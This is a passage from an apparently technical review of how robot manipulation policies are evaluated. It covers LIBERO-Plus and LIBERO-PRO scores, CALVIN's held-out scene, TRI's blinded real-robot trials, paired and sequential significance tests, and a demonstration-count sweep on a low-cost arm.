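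Training on altered scenes can also raise the score, but it changes what the test measures. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 new recordings with the pipeline that produced their test variants. After training on them, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 92.8% of rollouts with new camera viewpoints, up from 55.6%. They describe this as robustness to unseen variations. The exact viewpoints may be new, but the policy has trained on many others, much as a Procgen agent tested on new levels has trained on other levels of the same game. Part of the gain could also come from the amount of data, since the standard set has only about 2,000 recordings. A control trained on 20,000 recordings of unaltered scenes would separate the two effects.

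The extra data helped much less with new starting poses, raising the score only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so training on a kind of change evidently does not guarantee success with it. A different model, UniVLA, scored 46.2% without this training.

### Scores in late 2026

The best systems' scores no longer collapse as they did in 2025. In the original LIBERO-Plus comparison, the highest total among the ten models that had not trained on altered scenes was 69.6%. Since then, *MachEmbodied-U0* has reported 82.5% and *StellaVLA* (2026) 85.1%, both without training on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, but after fine-tuning on "the official demonstrations", which could mean either the original LIBERO recordings or the LIBERO-Plus training set.

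With in-context adaptation, StellaVLA beat a comparable model by 23.5 points on new camera viewpoints, but by only 0.1 points on new object layouts. *StellaVLA* attributes the small layout gain to the demonstration in the model's input, which shows where objects were in a different layout.

LIBERO-PRO remains harder. Recent papers often report results only for its two most difficult changes, new positions and new tasks, on which π0.5 had averaged 11.0%. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reaches 45.0%. *AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists another single policy at 50.0% and a larger system at 82.4%. In the larger system, the coding agent Claude Code plans the task and uses the same policy to carry out movements.

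The 82.4% score is on tasks the system had already explored. It tried each altered task from one starting state, saved what worked, and was then tested from ten other starting states. Liu, Xu and colleagues also trained their own, smaller planner on the altered tasks from 34 starting states, and it scored 71.0% from ten others. In both cases, only the starting states were new, as in the original LIBERO. LIBERO-Plus is a fairer test of generalisation for the smaller planner, which had not trained on that benchmark's changes. The planner scored 72.2% there, up from 19.2% before training.

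LIBERO-Plus scores from different papers are not always comparable:

- The released code contains an error that *Flex-π* (2026) describes. In six of the seven kinds of change, it adds labels for things like the camera viewpoint to the instruction, which should have stayed the same. This could hurt a policy that reads its instructions, while one that ignores them would be unaffected. *Flex-π* corrects the error for the models it tests, so its scores do not belong in the same table as older ones.
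- Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Δ*, report results for only four of the seven kinds: wording, lighting, background and layout. They leave out camera viewpoint and starting pose, which had caused the most trouble for earlier models.
- The five difficulty levels depend on how four models performed when Fei and colleagues built the benchmark. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 80.4% at level 1 and 53.3% at level 5, but a variant that was hard for those four models need not be hard for a newer one.

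With 10,030 rollouts, sampling noise is small. At a success rate of 70%, the 95% interval extends less than one point to each side. *PAIR* (Feng, Sun and Li, 2026) reports 64.2 ± 0.4% across three trained copies of its model. But all the variants come from 40 tasks. If success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier worked example, the estimated success rate on new tasks has a standard error of about 4 points.

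LIBERO-Plus, the harder test, separates models better. Feng and colleagues' method improved an existing model by 1.1 points on LIBERO, from 97.3% to 98.4%, and by 5.1 points on LIBERO-Plus.

### Naming what changed

A single generalisation score depends heavily on the mix of changes in the test. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* succeeded in 93% of rollouts with reworded instructions, 72% with altered objects, 18% with new positions and 21% with new tasks. The average is 51%, but the same policy would score much higher on a benchmark with more rewordings and fewer new positions.

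The 22 axes that Gao and colleagues defined, under the name ★-Gen, offer a vocabulary for more exact claims. Most of the changes in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus fit one of them:

| Change | ★-Gen axis | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting, image noise | Image augmentations | Images |
| Background, extra objects | Visual scene | Images |
| Camera position | Viewpoint | Images |
| Reworded instruction | Language rephrase | Instruction |
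| Moved target object | Object poses | Images and movement |
| Request for another object in the scene | Noun grounding | Instruction and movement |

The table shows a problem with the "object layout" score in LIBERO-Plus. The score combines extra objects with moved targets, although only moved targets require a new movement. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, the performance of five models fell little when extra objects appeared but fell sharply when the target moved.

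The ★-Gen axes also help to catch misleading labels. *Leap-VLA* reports 68.4% for "robot embodiment", which in ★-Gen means a new arm, gripper or hand. The LIBERO-Plus test behind that figure uses the same arm in a different starting pose, which has no axis of its own in ★-Gen.

In these terms, researchers might write, "After fine-tuning on standard LIBERO, the policy succeeds in 18% of rollouts when the objects move and the instruction stays the same." They should also report how far the objects moved, since an axis specifies only the kind of change. Gao and colleagues used 14 of their 22 axes in more than 1,600 trials on real robots. It is easier to change one factor and keep everything else fixed in a simulator. Researchers who try to recreate a scene from somebody else's dataset on a real robot may accidentally change several factors.

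### CALVIN holds out one scene

CALVIN, a benchmark from 2022, separates training and test scenes more strictly than LIBERO. It contains four simulated environments, A to D. In the usual test of generalisation, the policy trains in A, B and C and then attempts 1,000 chains of five tasks in D. The score is the average number of tasks it completes before its first failure. With Feng and colleagues' method, OpenVLA-OFT completed at least one task in 97.6% of chains, at least two in 93.1%, and all five in 76.8%. Its score was 4.40, compared with 4.28 without the method.

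This is much better evidence of generalisation to a new scene than a LIBERO score, but there is only one new scene, which is too few to estimate how much scores vary between scenes. If the spread is 0.25, as assumed earlier for environments, the standard error for a claim about new scenes in general is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Feng and colleagues' best CALVIN score is 4.53 ± 0.03, but the ± 0.03 comes from three training seeds and doesn't include how the score might change in another new scene.

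Testing on D for years also creates a risk that developers will keep designs that happen to work well there. They could rotate the split, for example by training on A, B and D and testing on C. Holding out each of the four scenes in turn would show whether D is unusually easy.

CALVIN also changes several things at once. Gao and colleagues' table marks seven axes for it, including the appearance of the scene, the positions of objects and the wording of instructions. If a policy does worse in D, we can't tell why from the overall score. It is easier to tell with LIBERO-Plus, because most of its scores come from changing one factor in a familiar scene.

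### Training and testing in the same simulator

LIBERO, its two modified versions and CALVIN all test policies in the simulator that produced their training data. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages policies to fit the simulator's quirks and makes real-world generalisation hard to assess. Changing the camera angle or table texture doesn't remove the overlap, because the same simulator still generates the graphics and physics.

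For their own benchmark, Yang and colleagues therefore used policies fine-tuned only on recordings of real robots. They tested these policies on 120 simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl in a bin. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of rollouts, and π0 succeeded in 5.0%. Both succeed in more than 90% of rollouts on standard LIBERO after fine-tuning on its demonstrations.

The two sets of scores measure different things, because the RoboLab tasks are different and the policies had no demonstrations of them. The policies had also learned from real images but were tested on simulated ones, so some failures may be due to the graphics and would not happen on a real robot. Yang and colleagues report that results on their benchmark correlate with those on real-world benchmarks. With five policies, this is useful evidence that the ranking carries over, but it doesn't establish that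 a policy that succeeds 28% of the time in the simulator would succeed equally often in a real kitchen.

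## Toyota Research Institute's blind trials: how many rollouts separate two robot policies

Tests on real robots avoid the doubts about simulators, but they are slow. Someone has to set up the scene before every rollout, watch the robot and decide whether it succeeded, so many papers compare policies on only ten or twenty rollouts each. In July 2025, the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) published a much larger comparison, with 1,800 rollouts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

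*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) tests whether training on many tasks makes a robot better at a particular one. The team pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, about a third from its own recordings of 532 tasks and the rest from public datasets.

The team then compared three policies with the same network design. The single-task policy learned only from demonstrations of the test task. The pretrained model attempted the task without further training. The fine-tuned model was the pretrained model trained further on the same demonstrations as the single-task policy. All the robots have two arms and work at a table. In this section, "environment" means that table with its objects, lighting and cameras.

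### Blind trials in bundles

The team ran each policy for 50 real or 200 simulated rollouts per task and condition. They divided the real rollouts into bundles, each with one rollout per policy. All the rollouts in a bundle began from the same starting condition and ran in random order. If one policy had run in the morning and another in the afternoon, a change in the light could have looked like a difference between the policies.

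To restore the scene, evaluators laid the live camera image over a picture of the desired starting condition and moved the objects until the two matched. This worked well for objects close to the table, but tall objects looked distorted in the overlay. In crowded scenes, evaluators sometimes misplaced or forgot an object.

The evaluators did not know which policy was running. This matters because they decided when the robot had succeeded, become dangerous or stopped making progress, and ended the rollout then. Someone who hoped that one policy would win might have given it more time, which can make a large difference. When the team applied the simulator's fixed time limit to the real rollouts of a task in which the robot turns a mug upright, the single-task policy's success rate fell from 84% to 46% and the fine-tuned model's from 88% to 50%.

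The gap between the two policies was 4 points either way. Success rates depend heavily on how hard the task is, so the team treats the differences between policies as its main results. It aimed for success rates around 50%, because two policies that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail are hard to tell apart.

Evaluators also filled in a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about the steps of the task. The rubric for setting a breakfast table has twelve questions, such as whether the robot opened the cabinet and whether it put the bowl on the tray. Task completion is the share of steps achieved. A robot that does everything except place the spoon scores 92% on task completion, but its rollout still counts as a failure.

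Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts, some of them from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases and with 6.25% of the rubric answers. Random mistakes at this rate hardly affect a comparison. If 2.31% of outcomes were recorded wrongly, a true gap of 20 percentage points would shrink to about 19. Mistakes that favour one policy could distort the comparison more, and blinding helps to prevent those.

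### Tasks absent from pretraining

An "unseen" task in this study is one absent from pretraining. The fine-tuned model and the single-task policy both trained on 196 to 533 demonstrations of the task before the test. The study therefore measures how well pretraining prepares a model to learn a new task. The team did not expect the pretrained model to perform unseen tasks without fine-tuning and left it out of the main comparisons on those tasks.

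Three of the eight unseen simulated tasks took place in familiar scenes and closely resembled seen tasks. In one, the robot moved an avocado from a bowl to a bin, and the pretraining tasks included the same movement with an apple. The other five took place in a kitchen scene that the team had kept out of pretraining. They involved several steps, such as sorting fruit and vegetables into separate containers.

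Finding unseen tasks for the real robots was harder because the team had been recording demonstrations for years. It designed five long tasks that were not in its collection: slicing an apple, fitting a rotor to a bicycle wheel, setting a breakfast table, cleaning a litter box and clearing a kitchen counter. The team defines "unseen" by its own recordings, so similar tasks could still occur in the public data.

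To test distribution shift, the team changed the lighting, textures and camera settings in simulation. On real robots, it used new objects and clutter, or moved the task to a station that had not contributed demonstrations for fine-tuning. The team chose these changes after informal trials, avoiding any that would make policies fail from most starting conditions. This keeps the comparison informative but leaves harsher changes untested.

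### Fine-tuned specialists against training from scratch

The table shows how often the fine-tuned model's success rate was statistically better than the single-task policy's.

| Tasks | Normal conditions | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Seen, real | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Unseen, simulated, familiar scenes | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unseen, simulated, new kitchen | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
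| Unseen, real | 2 of 5 | no results |

The "2 of 5" for seen real tasks counts combinations of a task and a type of shift. When the team pooled the tasks in each group, the fine-tuned model was significantly better every time.

Under distribution shift, the number of seen simulated tasks with a significant result rose from 3 to 10 out of 16, which suggests that pretraining helps most when conditions change. This count is crude, since a small change in the gap between policies can push a task over the significance threshold. But the pooled gap in simulation also widened under distribution shift, which supports the team's conclusion.

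The fine-tuned model was significantly worse than the single-task policy on one of the 16 tasks in each condition. Under normal conditions, that task was turning a cup upside down, which the fine-tuned model did in 33.5% of rollouts and the single-task policy did in 68.5%. In almost half of the fine-tuned model's rollouts, the robot never left its starting position.

Of the three policies, only the pretrained model does many tasks with one set of weights. In simulation it performed about as well overall as the single-task policies. In eight comparisons on real robots it was never significantly better than them and was significantly worse in three. On the task of putting a kiwi in the centre of the table, the pretrained model succeeded in 20% of real rollouts, the single-task policy in 44% and the fine-tuned model in 82%. The study is good evidence that pretraining helps when the model is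 then fine-tuned on a single task, but it offers little support for using one policy for every task.

The policies rarely succeeded at the long unseen tasks, so success rates could not separate many of them, and task completion was more informative. Measured by task completion, the fine-tuned model was significantly better in four of the five real tasks. In the simulated kitchen, it was significantly better in four of five tasks under both normal conditions and distribution shift, whereas success rates under shift separated the policies in only one task.

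The long unseen tasks count as at most ten environments when judging a claim about new tasks in general, however many rollouts each had, and five of them share one kitchen. The pooled tests don't account for the uncertainty that comes from having so few environments. The consistency of the results is better evidence, because the fine-tuned model had the higher success rate in every long task where the difference was significant.

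### How much data pretraining saves

The team also compared the two policies on the five kitchen tasks after training them on 15%, 50% and 100% of each task's 392 demonstrations. The fine-tuned model had significantly higher task completion at all three amounts. Its success rate was significantly higher at 50% and 100% but not at 15%, because both policies rarely succeeded with so little data.

The team estimates that the fine-tuned model needs less than 30% of the data to match a policy trained from scratch. They interpolated this figure from the results at 15% and 50%, so the saving is less certain than the number of rollouts might suggest. On real robots, the team varied the amount of training data for only one task, setting the breakfast table. The model fine-tuned on 15% of the data, or about 34 demonstrations, beat the single-task policy trained on all 229.

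In another experiment, the team pretrained four models on increasing amounts of data (a quarter of its own tasks, half of them, all of them, and all of them plus the public data), then fine-tuned each on 15% of the kitchen demonstrations. Task completion rose with every increase in pretraining data, and all four models beat a policy trained from scratch. Each average comes from about 1,000 rollouts, and the differences were statistically significant. The team pretrained only one model for each amount of data, so luck in pretraining could have affected the difference between one amount and the next, but chance alone would put the five policies in the expected order only 1 time in 120.

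### From counts to a verdict

The team shows the uncertainty of each success rate as a Beta posterior. The calculation starts by treating every possible success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k successes in n rollouts, the plausibility of a true rate p is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The fine-tuned model succeeded in 41 of 50 rollouts of the kiwi task, so there is a 95% probability that its true success rate is between about 69% and 90%. The single-task policy succeeded in 22, which gives a range of about 31% to 58%. The method also works when a policy never succeeds. The single-task policy failed all 50 rollouts of the breakfast task, so there is a 95% probability that its true success rate there is below 5.7%.

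The team uses a separate hypothesis test to decide whether two policies differ. Comparing three policies pairwise takes three tests per task, and if each has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive can approach 15%. The team therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each comparison must be significant at the 1.67% level.

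The correction covers comparisons within each task, but not across the 16 tasks in a chart. If the fine-tuned and single-task policies were equally good on all 16, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference in at least one. Ten significant wins are far too many for chance to explain. The single defeat under distribution shift, in a plate-stacking task, might be due to chance.

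The charts summarise the test results by labelling each policy with one or more letters. Policies that share a letter are not statistically distinguishable. If three policies are labelled "a", "ab" and "b", the first and third differ significantly, but the second is not distinguishable from either.

### How many pairs a comparison needs

The policies in a bundle share a starting condition, so their outcomes can be compared in pairs. A pair in which both policies succeed or both fail gives no information about which is better, so the test depends on the pairs in which only one succeeds.

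Suppose each pair scores +1 if only the new policy succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates δ, the gap between the two success rates. Let π be the share of starting conditions on which only one policy succeeds. The variance of one score is then π − δ², which equals π if the policies are equally good.

With n pairs, the average must reach 1.96√(π/n) to be significant at the 5% level. To reach that threshold in 80% of experiments, the true gap has to exceed it by 0.84 standard errors, as in the power calculation for training seeds:

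δ = 1.96√(π/n) + 0.84√((π − δ²)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96√π + 0.84√(π − δ²))² / δ²

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on robot hands, uses this formula to plan comparisons. The table shows how many pairs the formula requires for two gap sizes.

| Starting conditions with different outcomes | Pairs for a 20-point gap | Pairs for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
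| 20% | 37 | 155 |
| 30% | 57 | 233 |
| 40% | 77 | 312 |
| 50% | 96 | 390 |

Suppose two policies have true success rates of 50% and 70%, and their outcomes differ on 30% of starting conditions. In 57 pairs of rollouts, on average, only the better policy will succeed in about 14 and only the worse one in about 3. In the other 40, both policies will succeed or both will fail.

If the outcomes were independent, the two policies would disagree on 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 50% of starting conditions. The comparison would then need 96 pairs, about the same as the 93 rollouts per policy for an unpaired test. Pairing reduces the number of rollouts needed only if conditions that are hard for one policy also tend to be hard for the other. Errors in restoring the scene and randomness in the policies' actions both reduce this benefit. Abuelsamen assumed the 30% disagreement rate because published papers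 do not report it, so researchers would have to measure it in a pilot.

Smaller gaps take many more trials to detect. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. With the TRI team's 50 real rollouts, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 21 points if the policies disagree on 30% of starting conditions, and 27 points if they disagree on half. With 200 simulated rollouts, those gaps fall to 11 and 14 points. Correcting for three comparisons raises the 57 pairs to 76. Two policies could therefore differ by 10 or 15 points on a single real task without the test finding a significant difference.

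### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A large difference between two policies may be obvious long before the fiftieth rollout, but stopping as soon as an ordinary test gives p < 0.05 is a mistake, because each look at the data is another chance for a false positive. Ten evenly spaced looks raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 19%.

A sequential test sets a stricter threshold to keep the chance of a false positive across all checks of the data below 5%. For success rates, the TRI team followed the sequential approach of *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), analysing the pairs one at a time until the test was conclusive or the data ran out.

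In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) developed a sequential test that works like a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with one euro and bets part of their money on the new policy before each pair of rollouts. If the gambler bets half their money each time, the total grows by 50% when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. The test declares the new policy better once the total reaches 20 euros, which at this stake takes eight wins if there are no losses.

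If the new policy is no better, the gambler can't expect to gain money, and the chance of ever turning one euro into 20 is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore check the total after every pair and stop whenever they like. (The paper's theorem describes the 5% as the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test declared it better. The proof actually limits the probability of declaring it better when it is not.)

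The guarantee assumes independent rollouts, so a robot that slowly overheats or an evaluator who changes the scene during the day could invalidate it. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the estimated gap, because a test is most likely to stop after a lucky run. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for this, so Abuelsamen recommends reporting a confidence sequence, an interval designed to stay valid whenever the researcher stops.

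### Partial credit

The betting test also accepts partial credit. If the new policy completes 80% of a task's steps and the old one 50%, the gambler wins less than if the new policy had succeeded and the old one had failed completely. Snyder and colleagues applied this test to the TRI team's rollouts of the ten long unseen tasks. For comparison, they ran a sequential test called STEP, which uses only success and failure. The table shows how many rollouts per policy each test needed to show that the fine-tuned model was better.

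| Task | Success or failure | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Move vegetables to a larger container (simulated) | 154 | 38 |
| Put containers on a plate (simulated) | 169 | 33 |
| Put fruit in a container and cover it (simulated) | 40 | 10 |
| Sort fruit and vegetables (simulated) | 77 | 18 |
| Turn a container upside down (simulated) | no decision in 200 | no decision in 200 |
| Clear the kitchen counter (real) | 23 | 16 |
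| Set the breakfast table (real) | 15 | 12 |
| Slice an apple (real) | no decision in 50 | 29 |
| Clean the litter box (real) | no decision in 50 | 36 |
| Fit a bicycle rotor (real) | no decision in 50 | no decision in 50 |

The original design used 2,000 simulated rollouts for these comparisons. Stopping early would have reduced this to 1,280 with success rates, or to 598 (70% fewer) with partial credit. On real robots, the total would have fallen from 500 to 376 with success rates, or to 286 with partial credit. An older betting test needed 260 with partial credit, so the savings on this dataset come from early stopping and finer scores rather than from the new test.

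Using STEP, Snyder and colleagues found a significant difference in success in four of the simulated kitchen tasks, compared with three in the TRI team's analysis. The two teams used different tests, and Snyder and colleagues looked only for evidence that the fine-tuned model was better. A dataset with the same title as the TRI study (2026) contains the data behind the study's charts, so other researchers can try further methods.

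A policy can also earn more partial credit without finishing the task more often, and an unfinished task, such as a half-sliced apple, may be of little use to the robot's owner. The score depends on the rubric too, since every step counts equally regardless of its difficulty. Researchers should write the rubric before the trials so that they can't choose steps that favour their own policy. Partial credit is most useful for finding out whether a change in training had any effect, but a claim that a robot is ready for use needs success rates.

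### One checkpoint and a late discovery

All the intervals and tests in the TRI study apply only to the checkpoints evaluated. The team did not repeat the training with different seeds, which it says would have been very expensive. If each method's success rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap between two trained policies would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, even with unlimited rollouts.

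The team fine-tuned a separate model for each task, so luck in fine-tuning partly averages out over 16 tasks. Luck in pretraining does not, because all the fine-tuned models in the main comparison start from the same pretrained weights.

After the trials, the team found an error in its pretraining code. The code rescales positions and movements to a common range, using settings specific to each data source, but some recordings had been rescaled with the wrong source's settings. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team trained a corrected model and tested it without fine-tuning on the 16 seen simulated tasks. The corrected model differed little from the original under normal conditions, but under distribution shift it was significantly better on four tasks and overall.

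The error therefore probably made pretraining look somewhat less useful than it is. This is uncertain for the fine-tuned models, since further training could have reduced the error's effect. Blind evaluators and 50 rollouts per task gave a reliable comparison of the policies as trained, but careful statistics can't detect a mistake in the training itself.

### Ten rollouts in other papers

The TRI team could detect many of the effects it found only because it ran more rollouts than is usual in robotics. It warns that many robotics papers may be reporting noise because they run too few.

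Abuelsamen's survey, published in October 2026, supports this concern for robot hands. Of 113 papers on learned methods, 70 state a number of trials. Only 39 clearly give the number of trials behind each success rate, most commonly ten (16 papers). Newer papers are slightly more likely to state the number, but the number of trials has not grown since 2024.

These counts are minimums. Abuelsamen rechecked 34 real-robot papers with no recorded trial count and found that 15 did report one, which raised the total from 55 to 70. The survey excludes most work on robots with simple grippers, such as TRI's, so the shares may differ for those robots.

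With ten rollouts per policy, a policy with a true success rate of 50% will match or beat one with a true rate of 70% about 24% of the time. A result of 8 successes against 3 is not significant by Fisher's exact test (p = 0.07). Yang and colleagues, who ran ten rollouts per task in their simulated household benchmark, estimate a 95% interval of about ±30 percentage points for a single task. They recommend at least 100 rollouts for claims about individual tasks.

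Abuelsamen would like reviewers to value 57 matched trials on one task more than 20 unmatched trials on each of five tasks. This is good advice for comparing two policies on that task, but it could weaken the evidence for a claim about unseen environments, because all 57 pairs would come from a single task. Abuelsamen similarly says that estimating an average success rate on unseen objects to within 10 points takes about 93 different objects, and that repeated trials with the same few objects cannot replace them.

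## From 12 to 200 demonstrations on one robot arm

On real robots, the TRI team varied the amount of training data for only one task. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, published in October 2026, Simon Cowling also varied it for one task, training four policies at five data sizes each. The task is to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls. The arm is an SO-101, which costs a few hundred dollars in parts. Cowling scored 1,340 rollouts over 17 days.

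Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learn the task from scratch, apart from an image encoder pretrained on photographs. ACT is a small transformer that predicts the arm's next 100 movements at once, and Diffusion Policy generates a sequence of movements by starting with random numbers and gradually removing the noise. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, are vision-language-action models already trained on recordings from other robots.

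The tests use the same table, balls and basket as the demonstrations. The only changes are new ball positions and dimmer light, so the results are not evidence about new objects or scenes. They are still useful because varying the number of demonstrations leads to the same problems when the tests use unseen environments.

### Nested sets and fixed placements

Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations with the balls in random positions and set 25 aside for later analysis. He arranged the other 200 in sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each containing all the smaller ones. If he had drawn each set separately, a policy might have done better with 50 demonstrations than with 25 just because the 50 happened to be clearer. At each size, all four policies learned from the same recordings.

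A limitation of the sweep is that it depends on one draw of demonstrations. Every policy trained on 12 demonstrations used the same 12, so a different 12 could have given a different result, and more training seeds would not reveal this. In a follow-up, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling worked out the balls' positions from camera images. In two of the ten test arrangements, the green ball was 60 mm and 38 mm from the nearest green-ball position in the 12-demonstration set, compared with a median of 25 mm. Those two arrangements also had the lowest success rates. Repeating the sweep with several independent series of nested sets would show how much the draw affects the results.

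Every model attempted the same ten arrangements of the balls, once each, in a series Cowling calls a block. Some arrangements were much harder than others. π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 20 rollouts with one arrangement and 6 of 20 with another. As with shared games, using the same arrangements prevents one model from scoring higher just because it got easier ones, but ten is a small sample of the possible ball positions.

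### Where the curves cross

The table shows successes out of all rollouts, with the 95% Wilson interval in brackets as percentages. The π0.5 results are for the better of two fine-tuning recipes, and the Diffusion Policy results are from training on demonstrations with the idle opening seconds removed.

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/40 (0–13) | 16/40 (26–55) | 2/40 (1–17) | 0/20 (0–16) |
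| 25 | 11/40 (16–43) | 28/40 (55–82) | 4/40 (4–23) | 6/20 (15–52) |
| 50 | 18/40 (31–60) | 27/40 (52–80) | 21/40 (37–67) | 25/50 (37–63) |
| 100 | 37/40 (80–97) | 30/40 (60–86) | 14/40 (22–50) | 6/30 (10–37) |
| 200 | 35/40 (74–95) | 29/40 (57–84) | 15/40 (24–53) | 12/30 (25–58) |

With 12 and 25 demonstrations, the pretrained policy, π0.5, leads ACT by 38 and 43 percentage points, and both gaps are clearly significant. With 25, it succeeds two and a half times as often as ACT. With 50, its lead falls to 23 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.07). With 100 and 200, ACT leads by 18 and 15 points, though neither lead is significant (p = 0.07 and 0.16). A researcher who had recorded only 100 demonstrations might therefore have concluded that pretraining is unnecessary.

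The evidence that π0.5 leads with few demonstrations is stronger than the evidence that ACT leads with many, which is not well established. Across the two largest demonstration sets combined, ACT succeeded in 72 of 80 rollouts and π0.5 in 59 of 80 (p ≈ 0.01), but nobody planned that comparison before seeing that both gaps favoured ACT. Even a real gap could come from the test conditions, because Cowling tested ACT in September at 223 to 394 lux and π0.5 in October at 117 to 209 lux, and never tested π0.5 in brighter light. The TRI team avoided this problem by mixing the policies within each bundle of rollouts.

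Unlike the TRI evaluators, Cowling knew which policy he was testing, and he recorded the demonstrations, ran the tests and scored them alone. A fixed time limit and a simple rule for success left him less room for judgement than the TRI evaluators had. He later checked his scores against the camera and joint recordings, which contradicted them in 27 of the 1,340 rollouts. Sixteen successes became failures and six failures became successes, so most of these errors favoured the robot. The check covered whether the arm moved, whether it held the ball and whether the ball left the table, but not how carefully he had set up the scene for each policy.

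Simulator results also depend on the number of demonstrations. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned six vision-language-action models on LIBERO. With all 432 demonstrations of the Spatial suite, five of the models succeed in 97% to 99% of rollouts. With 50 demonstrations for the whole suite, or about five per task, the same five range from 31% to 94%. Benchmarks usually compare models at a single data size. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), for example, gives nine policies the same 500 demonstrations and 40,000 training steps. Its ranking could change with 50 demonstrations.

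Summarising a curve in one number can also mislead. Cowling estimates that each doubling of the data multiplies π0.5's odds of success by 1.37 (95% interval 1.15 to 1.63). But almost all of the gain comes between 12 and 25 demonstrations, and the three later doublings add one success in 40.

### Testing twice and training twice

Even with the same policy and data, two blocks can differ because of rollout noise or the training seed. Cowling tested ten checkpoints more than once, which gave twelve pairs of blocks. On average, the two blocks in a pair differed by 2 successes out of 10. One π0.5 checkpoint succeeded 4 times in one block and 8 times in a later one.

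The checkpoints' totals were no more consistent than coin tosses, since two series of ten tosses differ by 1.8 heads on average. In the twelve pairs, 40 of 120 arrangements switched between success and failure, compared with about 44 expected from independent draws. One success in an arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the policy has mastered it. Chance is an unlikely explanation only when two blocks of ten differ by about six successes or more.

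To find out whether training seeds matter, Cowling compared the spread between blocks with the spread that independent draws would produce. The four copies of SmolVLA trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 rollouts, or 5.25 on average. If all four had the same true success rate of 52.5%, the variance of a block's count would be

10 × 0.525 × 0.475 = 2.49

The squared distances of the four counts from their average, 5.25, add up to 24.75. Dividing this sum by 2.49 gives 9.9, and dividing again by 3 gives a ratio of 3.3. The second divisor is 3 rather than 4 because the average was calculated from the same four counts. Chance alone would give a ratio of 1 on average, and would produce a spread as large as SmolVLA's only about 2% of the time.

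The next table shows the ratio over all five data sizes, with p-values in brackets.

| Policy | Between trained copies | Between repeated tests of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1.4 (0.16) | no repeated tests |
| π0.5 | 1.3 (0.25) | 1.4 (0.21) |
| SmolVLA | 1.6 (0.06) | no repeated tests |
| Diffusion Policy | 3.0 (0.02) | 2.2 (0.07) |

Copies of π0.5 did not detectably differ. For SmolVLA, the overall evidence of a difference is borderline, but the copies clearly differed in how often the arm moved at all. This difference was clearest among the four copies from the first section, which trained on 200 demonstrations (p = 0.001).

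Diffusion Policy's results are the hardest to interpret. With 100 demonstrations, one copy succeeded in 6 of 10 rollouts and the other in none, and the second copy failed all ten again when Cowling repeated the test. This is good evidence that the copies differ. But with 200 demonstrations, the second copy succeeded 7 times and then, six days later, only twice, so some of the variation may come from changes in the room or the robot between test days.

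The repeated tests also distort Diffusion Policy's curve. The copy that always failed with 100 demonstrations was tested twice, so it accounts for 20 of the 30 rollouts at that size. If each copy counts equally, the drop between 50 and 100 demonstrations shrinks from 30 points to 17. With two copies per size, the drop is weak evidence that more data made the policy worse.

Such dips are common, and researchers explain them differently. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) reports that for many combinations of policy and simulated task, success did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations. It suggests that small sets may be enough and that the greater variety in larger sets does not always help. In *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026), a model's error in predicting a robot's motion falls from 6.9% to 4.3% as the training data grow from 20% to 80% of the full set, then rises to 4.6% with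 all the data. The paper attributes the rise to the training seed, which is plausible, but its results come from only one trained model at each size. Training with several seeds at the sizes before and after a dip would help to separate these explanations.

Finding no difference between copies doesn't show that they are equal. Suppose the true success rate varies between copies with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 50%. With ten rollouts per copy, the expected ratio is only about 1.4, close to the values for ACT and π0.5, and evaluation noise makes up about 70% of the variance between copies. With a hundred rollouts per copy, the ratio would be about 5, and the variation would be easy to detect. In Reveron-Fonseca's simulated ball-fetching task, where rollouts are easy to run, noise made up only 16% of the variance between seeds for one network and 37% for the other.

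### Fixed steps, fixed passes or tuning

Each policy trained for the same number of steps at every data size. π0.5 trained for 6,000 steps of 32 frames, or 192,000 frames in total. That amounts to 31 passes through the 12-demonstration set (about 6,100 frames) but only 1.9 through the 200-demonstration set (about 102,800 frames). The number of passes fell from 130 to 7.8 for ACT and from 208 to 12 for SmolVLA.

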